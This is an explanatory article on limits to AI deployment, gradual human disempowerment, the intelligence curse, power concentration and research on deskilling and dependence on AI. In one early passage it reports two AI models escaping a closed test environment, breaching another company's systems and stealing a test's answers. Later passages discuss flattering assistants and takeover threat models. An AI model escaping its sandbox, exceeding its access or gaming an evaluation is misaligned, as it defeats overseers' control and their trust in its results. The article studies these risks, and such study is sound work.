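# Limits on AI deployment: long-term consequences of spreading AI and who decides when to stop

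## What counts as a limit on AI deployment?

A limit on AI deployment is a rule or decision that keeps an artificial intelligence system out of use, allows it only under certain conditions, slows its introduction, or withdraws it. Parliaments, regulators and the companies that build AI systems all set such limits. A hospital also sets one when it tells its doctors not to let a chatbot write a diagnosis. Supporters of limits point to harms that AI already causes, or to the danger that people will later lose control of more capable systems. Opponents point to the medical, scientific and economic gains that limits would delay, and argue that rival companies and countries might carry on anyway.

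### From training to diffusion

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous amount of computation over text, images and other data. This adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company. Deployment is broader and means putting a trained system to use, inside a company or with the public. A company may use a model for months without releasing it.

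An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why the difference matters. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they took the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on them. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applied only after release would not have covered it.

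Diffusion is the spread of AI through an economy and society as more people and institutions adopt it. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has spread through workplaces and institutions faster than the personal computer or the commercial internet did, according to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025). User counts do not measure reliance, because they include someone who asks for a recipe once a week on the same basis as a programmer who hands over most of the working day. One company can decide to deploy a model, but diffusion results from millions of separate decisions by employers, schools and households, and a rule for the company may have little effect on those decisions.

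How far a developer can reverse a deployment depends on where the model's weights are stored. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users access it over the internet. The host can change the safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, then copy the model, train it further, run it on their own machines and pass it on without the developer seeing. The developer can take down the original files, but copies survive on other sites and private disks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that no one can roll them all back. The developer can also publish a fix but must rely on users to install it, whereas a host can update the model for every user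 at once.

People are drawn to open weights by wider access, freedom to adapt the model and the ability to run it locally, but these same features cause the loss of control. That loss matters more because open models are not far behind closed ones. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates the lag at six months to a year. If that lag holds, a limit on hosted models alone may keep an ability out of circulation for only some months, until an open model that nobody can recall offers the same ability.

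### Five kinds of limit

Most of the limits in force or under discussion belong to one of five kinds.

- A use ban forbids AI for a given task, whatever the model. The European Union, for example, forbids social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour and the rating then counts against them.
- Permission under conditions allows a use within set bounds. Fully driverless cars run only in specific cities, as *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) notes.
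- A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stricter safeguards or a halt apply. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" tier, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls.
- A speed limit caps how fast developers may scale up or improve AI in a given period. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
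- A halt or recall stops a system that is already running. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with US export controls.

A use ban applies to a task regardless of how capable the model is, so lawmakers can write one before the technology exists. The ban on social scoring is nearly an example of this. *The Science Fiction Science Method* observes that governments cannot yet monitor everything their citizens do and score it in real time.

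A capability threshold needs a measurement that people accept, and that can be hard to get when it is needed. Several outside safety experts thought that the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed OpenAI's critical threshold. Nolan reported that, as of the end of July 2026, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

A speed limit restricts only the time between steps, not which tasks an AI may do or how capable it may be. The 14-day wait concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models in a repeating cycle. The worry is that the cycle could run faster than people can check its results.

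Some proposals don't fit neatly into one kind of limit. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) proposes a hard limit on the total computation used to train any one model, and another on how fast the finished model may run. He estimates that training a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, takes about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that running it at the speed at which people handle text takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ per second. Such a cap works much like a capability threshold, with computation used as a proxy for ability. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, but can't test a model's ability until the model exists. However, better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed cap would become looser every year.

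Some terms in the debate apply to all five kinds of limit. A pause is a temporary halt to training or deployment. A red line is a use or behaviour that a rule prohibits without exception. Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or body to halt an AI system, rather than only recommend halting it. A resumption condition is what the developer must show before a halted system may run again. OpenAI's pledge contains at least the outline of one, since development is to stay paused until better controls exist, but a pause that expires after six months has no such condition.

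### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that limits on a technology are hard to time. Early on, people can still control the technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

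Collingridge's example was the car, as retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908, it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, change was hard. Collingridge blamed interdependence. Other technologies come to rely on the first one, so changing it means changing many things at once. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political cause. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. By the time regulators act, the technology has a group of supporters who want it to continue.

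Programming at AI companies shows how quickly this can happen. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote the large majority of the code that went into its own codebase. At the start of those four years, a halt to AI coding tools would have barely affected such a company, and few people saw a reason to ask for one. A halt now would take away the systems that write most of its code. There is also now a reason to ask for one, because Anthropic warned in the same research that the world lacked the tools to pace the acceleration if it kept compounding. These are a company's own accounts, and their coding figures cover how much the models write. Judging how far the room for action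 has shrunk would require knowing how long engineers would need to take the work back.

AI may be a harder case than the car for another reason. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) argues that developers deploy AI continuously, including in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a bad effect only after serious harm. The paper also argues that the dilemma arises from decisions and institutions that people can alter, so it is not a law of nature.

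Collingridge held that nobody can predict the effects of a new technology, but he did not think control was hopeless. He concluded that people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to undo. Hosting a model, for example, is easier to correct than publishing its weights. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much to spend. Someone who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. Without some ability to predict effects, then, the advice cannot guide a choice. Croy proposes a weaker rule, based on the idea that knowledge of a technology comes gradually. While that knowledge is scarce, developers should pursue several paths and make sure that some of them are correctable.

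Societies have also controlled risky technologies more successfully than the dilemma alone would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power as successes. Their dangers were hard to calculate, but they were confined to a fairly small number of facilities or standard designs, with competent operators and layers of backup. The article's difficult cases include technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities, and risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation. AI seems to share features with both groups. Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, is a little like nuclear power because only a handful of companies do it, but the use of those models by a billion people is not like nuclear power at all.

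### What, when and who

Arguments about limits often merge three questions: what to limit, when to act, and who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, addressed all three. It called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but did not ask for limits on models already in use. It asked AI companies to carry out the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. It also said that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". The letter has 31,810 signatures.

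Critics rejected the letter for different reasons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026) reports that the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell thought it ignored the misuse of existing AI in favour of hypothetical threats. Amodei objected to the timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still holds that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were incapable of significant deception and could not work as agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools with little supervision. Researchers would have learned little from them in the extra time; he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. As for who decides, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, in remarks that Gardels quotes in *When To Stop AI*, expected governments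 to act as referees, with a regulator strong enough to restrict the training or release of the most dangerous models. The questions of when to pause and who decides are separate, so someone may accept Amodei's view of the timing and still deny that the head of an AI company should set the pace.

After 2023 the demands grew stricter and more varied. Aguirre's essay of February 2024 proposed caps of indefinite length in place of the six-month pause. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, now with 134,015 signatures, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. In 2026 calls to slow down began to come from inside the industry. Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown or temporary pause in June, more than 1,200 employees of leading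 AI companies asked in July for the means to slow development if necessary, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September. He cited current developments, including AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in, rather than conjectures about later models. But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law that permanently bans superintelligent AI, according to the Common Dreams article *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

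## How could the spread of AI weaken human control over the long term?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe it in a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Many warnings about AI describe a system that deceives its makers and seizes power, but this loss could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. Employers, officials and households could bring it about by adopting tools that do what their users ask.

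### Why institutions need people

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the idea from a nonprofit that gives career advice, divides the argument into six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large institutions serve human interests, roughly and on balance.
2. Votes and purchases help to keep them that way, and so does their need for human labour and thought.
3. Institutions that rely on AI in place of people will serve human interests less well.
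4. AI systems may win important roles partly because they follow their instructions more ruthlessly than people would, which makes the mismatch worse.
5. When one institution stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
6. People could therefore lose their influence bit by bit, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case could die out.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that although institutions also produce wars and pollution, humanity has still grown larger, richer and longer-lived. The argument rests mainly on the idea that institutions behave well because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from an implicit one. An institution that cannot function without people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

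Explicit controls on government, such as voting, depend on an implicit one, which is that rulers need people's cooperation. A ruler who ignores an election has to worry that tax officials will stay home and soldiers will refuse orders. If AI systems did both jobs, people could still vote, but a ruler could ignore the result at less risk. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series on the economics of advanced AI, argues that a military that relied on AI could act without the cooperation of large numbers of people.

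### The economy, culture and the state

People have influence in the economy as workers, managers and customers. Companies have to compete for scarce workers, and Drago and Laine cite the salaries, stock options and free laundry that Silicon Valley firms offer. They expect large office-based firms to stop hiring juniors first, and then to remove one layer of staff after another as AI improves, until a few firms employ nobody. They call this pyramid replacement, and admit that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow it down. Wages also give people influence as customers. If most households lost their wages, companies would turn to the buyers who still had money. Land, energy, computing power and robots would keep their value, and in the long run much of the economy could consist of firms and governments trading with one another, with hardly any human consumers.

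Culture has so far depended on human producers, and this has limited what it can become. A community whose beliefs left its members unable to work or feed themselves could not last. AI systems could keep producing films, songs and political arguments even if these harmed the audience. Tom Davidson's mostly critical essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that AI would remove this safeguard. But people would still be the audience, and Davidson expects them to copy people who visibly benefit from their choices. Kulveit, in a reply to the essay, objects that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it strongly influences demand. Another reader doubts that volume would decide the outcome, because if groups on the human side funded just 1% of the AI systems that make content, their output might still be about as engaging as the rest.

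Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep their formal authority but to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. 80,000 Hours suggests that, over time, officials might not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them.

A loss in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. If AI companies come to earn a large part of national income, they can pay for more lobbying and more media, and people who hear every day that AI makes better decisions will object less when a ministry hands its decisions over to AI. A government that collects much of its revenue from these companies also has a reason to relax the rules on automation, which raises the companies' share of income again. But the same links could protect people, since well-paid voters can support independent newspapers and elect governments that tax AI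 companies heavily. The argument therefore depends on some pressure in the harmful direction, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute mostly to competition.

### A state that no longer needs wages

An imaginary country has a national income of 1,000. Workers receive 600 of it as wages and owners of capital receive 400. The government taxes wages at 35% and capital income at 20%. Then AI takes over much of the work. National income doubles, but wages fall to 400 while capital income rises to 1,600.

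| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 210 | 140 |
| Tax from capital income | 80 | 320 |
| Total tax | 290 | 460 |
| Wages' share of total tax | 72% | 30% |
| Extra tax if wages rise by 5% | 10.5 | 7 |
| Extra tax if capital income rises by 5% | 4 | 16 |

The government is richer and could afford to treat everyone better, but its incentives have changed. Before automation, a school reform that raised wages by 5% would have brought in more than twice as much tax as a power station that raised capital income by 5%. Now the power station would bring in more than twice as much as the reform. A general strike would once have directly cut off 72% of revenue, and much of the rest as machines stood idle, but the direct share is now 30% and shrinks as automation continues. A finance minister might still fund the school reform because voters want it or because it is right, but no longer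 because it raises more revenue.

In the imaginary country, tax receipts fall from 29% to 23% of national income. Those numbers are invented, but *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of the European Union. Automation in the model shifts income towards capital, which governments tax more lightly than labour, and tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy. The paper concludes that AI is unlikely to ease the pressure on EU budgets, though much depends on how far governments expand public services, which need a lot of labour, as the economy grows. A plan to replace lost wages with payments from extra AI revenue would therefore have to compete with hospitals and schools for funding. The model does not test whether governments with such revenues neglect their citizens.

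### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's evidence on neglect comes from states that live off oil and minerals. Many of these countries grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a problem economists call the resource curse. In what Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse, AI takes the place of oil, and powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people once they have AI that can do people's work. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that a rise towards the oil states' figures, driven by taxes on AI companies, would be a sign that the intelligence curse has begun.

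But resource states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how threatened rulers feel, since a ruler who fears revolt may spend on public services to keep the peace. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a state with advanced AI, because such a state could spot most plots early and put down an uprising with drones.

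Norway avoided the curse in a different way. It was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Income that does not depend on citizens seems to strain a state, but good institutions can withstand it. It is less clear whether they could withstand AI. Oil runs out, which gives an oil state a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers.

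### Concentrated power and lock-in

The intelligence curse explains why the people in charge might neglect everyone else, but they remain in charge. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* focuses more on how few people might hold power. Automation lowers the value of other people's labour and lets a small group command a huge AI workforce. If AI research is automated, one developer might also pull far ahead of the rest. Such a group could seize existing institutions, or grow so rich that the institutions no longer matter. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a quieter version in which Americans still vote, and choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits. They are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. Qureshi, who interviewed her, also quotes her doubt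 that checks and balances, which evolved "to work at human speeds and human capability levels", would carry over to AI.

Lock-in means that present rulers or values become permanent. Drago and Laine argue that money alone rarely buys power today, because the most talented people are scarce, hard to identify and often more attached to their work than to their pay. Talented outsiders can therefore still gain power. But anyone who can pay for the hardware can copy an AI system that outperforms such people, so whoever already has capital when it arrives keeps the advantage. At best, they imagine a richer, more unequal Norway where everyone lives well but nobody can move up in society; a worse outcome is a hereditary aristocracy of AI trillionaires. They doubt that politics would correct this, because the large reductions in inequality in the past came from total war, revolution, state collapse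 and pandemics.

These claims differ on who ends up in control. A ruler who locks in a set of values controls the future, and a small group with concentrated power controls at least its own country. In the full version of gradual disempowerment, nobody is in control, not even the rich, and values keep drifting. Davidson finds concentration of power much more plausible. Davidson accepts that scenarios in which everyone loses power are coherent even if researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them. But Davidson guesses that these scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

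These claims also support conflicting policies. If a few companies or one government controlled advanced AI, they would face less competition and could more easily agree to stop, but they would hold enormous power. If everyone had it, no small group could dominate, but millions of competing adopters would find it harder to hold back. Drago discusses this tension between centralised safety and democratisation in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). He and Laine favour spreading AI because if a single actor controls it and turns out to be corrupt, nobody else has any recourse. They want developers to prioritise tools that make people more productive over tools that replace them. This would ease the conflict if customers preferred such tools, but their own account of competition gives some reason to doubt that customers would.

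### Sensible choices and an unwanted result

Suppose a worker costs a company $50,000 a year and an AI system can do the job for $10,000, the price Drago and Laine imagine for 2030. The company saves $40,000 by switching. The economy loses a customer, but the worker's spending was spread across hundreds of businesses, so the employer bears almost none of that loss. Nor does the company lose anything when the worker loses bargaining power. If another company keeps its worker on principle, it pays $40,000 more than its rivals for the same output, and if they drive it out of business, the job disappears anyway. This is a collective-action problem, in which each company does what makes sense given what the others are doing, but together they produce a result that none of them chose.

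Governments face similar competitive pressure. A state that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay everyone an income might fall behind a rival that put the same money into data centres. An army that insisted on human approval for each decision might lose to a faster one.

AI works well for its early adopters, so their own experience gives them no warning. 80,000 Hours describes a financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders and a politician who wins elections with an AI adviser. Their success persuades competitors to follow. Much later, a board might overrule its AI systems and see its share price plummet because the systems had the better strategy. By then the company can no longer stop relying on AI without heavy losses, much as Collingridge described for the car. A rule that binds all competitors would remove the penalty for holding back, but a national law, for instance, does not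 bind foreign rivals.

### Ownership and votes

A weakness in the economic part of the argument is that if people stop earning wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Davidson adds that owners could have AI systems invest for them, and that even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax these at more than 50% and pass the money on. People would also keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on this in its discussion of gradual disempowerment, arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

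Kulveit replies that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them. People who live entirely off shares or state payments cannot fall back on work if they lose that income, so they depend on the state's support just when the state has less need of them. Formal ownership can also stop giving the owner control. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the 13th century the king had a great deal of say over customs and could spend the proceeds. The revenue still carries the king's name, but he no longer controls it.

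Another reader of the essay found the comparison unconvincing because English kings fought to keep their power. Parliament's side beheaded one king and overthrew another, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. If owners of capital resisted as strongly, the struggle would be easy to see.

The objection is of limited comfort to most people. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of humanity owns much capital, and so expects economic power to become highly concentrated. Votes protect more people, and the evidence from oil states suggests that an established democracy can survive a large influx of revenue that doesn't come from its citizens' work. But votes count only as long as officials act on them, and in Hadshar's scenario human control weakens even though elections are still held on schedule.

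### Assistants that tell the truth

Leaders would presumably want to know if they were about to lose control. Davidson notes that a few countries and a fairly small number of companies lead in AI. If alignment is solved, their leaders could each have a truthful assistant far more intelligent than any human adviser. They would learn from it where competition was heading, and it could help them reach an agreement to avoid that outcome. Davidson struggles to see how the presidents of the United States and China would still compete themselves out of power with such advice.

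Kulveit asks whom a government's AI assistants would serve. If they are loyal to the institution, officials may end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If they are loyal to the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship. Davidson asks in response why the officials would not notice and change the assistants' goals.

Davidson's argument against his own position may be the most useful reply to it. Customers might prefer assistants that flatter them, leading companies to stop selling ones that raise awkward questions about AI. Governments might want advice that justifies whatever they are doing to keep up with rivals. Companies might then come to believe what their own products tell them, and no one would be warned. Even leaders who were warned might fail to agree, because neither side would let the other inspect its AI closely enough to trust its promises.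 Davidson found this argument more persuasive than he expected, but still thinks the scenario unlikely, because AI systems have to be truthful where people can check them and that habit might carry over to where people can't. Whether it does is an empirical question about how AI systems generalise. Even a truthful warning does not guarantee action, as decades of scientific reports on climate change have shown.

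Some critics go further and question whether handing over control would be bad. Davidson calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let well-aligned AI decide. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, drew a comparison with the aristocracy, which lost influence in the industrial revolution without many people regarding that as a bad thing. However, the aristocrats' descendants could still work and vote like everyone else, while the argument about AI is that work and votes would no longer give people influence. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society under benevolent AI management might look like a utopia, or that people might one day choose to cede the future to AI. It worries that they would do so by accident, on terms that few of them would accept.

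### Earlier automation

Machines have been replacing human labour for more than two centuries, and people in industrial countries have become richer and politically stronger. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect the pattern to continue. Drago and Laine think people gained because companies and states needed their work, and that AI may remove that need. An office laptop made analysts more productive but could not do the analysis, so companies still needed analysts. Industrial states needed skilled workers and inventive scientists, which gave them a reason to build schools and allow a good deal of freedom.

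Older technologies did not always strengthen ordinary people. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on metalworking. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons, and power became concentrated. Power spread out again with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry. On this view, a technology's effect on who holds power depends on whether rulers need many people to use it.

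It remains uncertain whether AI will make human work unnecessary. Drago and Laine cite economic modelling by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse if AI automates every task, but fall sharply and later recover if some tasks can't be automated. They also quote Barnett's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. Wages could fall a long way and still be above subsistence, but people keep some leverage as long as they are still worth paying.

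### From lost jobs to lost control

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues leave out society's response. In their account, every feedback makes matters worse, and nobody organises, rebels or changes the rules, even as people lose their livelihoods. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The petitions, employee letters and bills of recent years fit this view better than they fit a society that doesn't protest. But Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off severe social conflict before the technology arrives. The gradual scenario may therefore be too pessimistic about society's response and also understate the conflict along the way.

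Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would give people years to study the problem, with AI to help them, whereas a coup or a hostile AI system might leave no time to respond. Davidson concludes that most of the work can wait. But waiting also carries a risk, because people may become more dependent on AI as they learn more about the problem. The size of that risk depends on whether people notice their loss of influence while they can still reverse it, and neither side has shown how long they would have to do so.

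*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the final step, permanent disempowerment, as a state in which people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. A country could automate most of its jobs and rely on AI for most of its advice without meeting either condition, as long as its citizens could still challenge decisions and change the arrangements. Researchers have begun to measure lost skills and dependence on AI, but these measurements mainly concern the early part of the path to disempowerment. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to work on the problem, says it feels very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are.

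## What evidence is there of dependence, lost skills and lost influence?

Much of the evidence so far concerns individuals' skills, which are fairly easy to test because researchers can take the AI away and see how well people manage. It is harder to tell whether people who rely on AI lose influence over their own lives, and harder still to tell whether a whole society loses influence over its own affairs.

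### Doctors working without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors had grown used to a tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced the tool at the end of 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

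The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But the clinics' work had also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the rate before the tool arrived, although that difference could be chance. If it is not, either the tool did not fully make up for what the doctors had lost, or the patients and working conditions had also changed.

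*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test in Norway that found no loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it barely changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%, which was not detectably different from the starting point after adjusting for differences between patients.

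The Norwegian trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and a 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, notes that much of what AI adds is the detection of very small adenomas. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, whereas in Norway it was withdrawn permanently. A doctor who expects the tool back tomorrow may look less carefully today, and that lapse of attention would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

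AI may even help beginners to learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors trained without it, but the study used past records of only six people. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez reviews the wider evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning, and treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for a gain like that, as long as the AI is rarely unavailable or wrong. People do not always notice the AI's mistakes. In experiments that Sánchez reviews, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave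 wrong suggestions or missed a cancer.

### Learning with AI help

Unlike experienced doctors, students are still acquiring their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam.

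Anthropic found a similar gap among 52 software engineers, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). They all did the same basic coding task, half with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. The trial covered a single task, so it doesn't measure what happens to a programmer over a career.

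The effect seems to depend on which part of the work people hand over. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking for simulated AI help, and then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when they had to give up less to get help. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may come from slower learners asking more. In another trial, of 968 people, participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, a large effect.

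People who use AI to support their practice can look the same from outside as people who use it to replace practice. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice site that does not enforce any restriction on AI, and linked them to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI as a replacement and let through those who use it as support. These programmers are unusually dedicated, and they were not randomly assigned to either way of using AI. But if the interpretation is right, schools and employers could use occasional AI-free tests to check who has learned the skill.

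The longest period of reliance in this evidence involved a technology other than AI. Scientific American describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his team examined accountants who had lost an automated accounting system after using it for more than a decade. The accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

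Losing a skill does not always mean losing influence. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues note that people who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they want using GPS. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An AI assistant could contribute to this by confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, declaring a user's partner "toxic", or writing all of a user's romantic messages.

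Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The ratings mostly concern a conversation's potential to disempower the user rather than proven harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

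Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence, with some users asking whether to shower or eat first. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

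The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this test counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. Moderate cases were roughly five to fifty times as common as severe ones, so misrating a small share of them could inflate the severe rates considerably. But proven harm is probably undercounted. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted against their values in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but users who later regret following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

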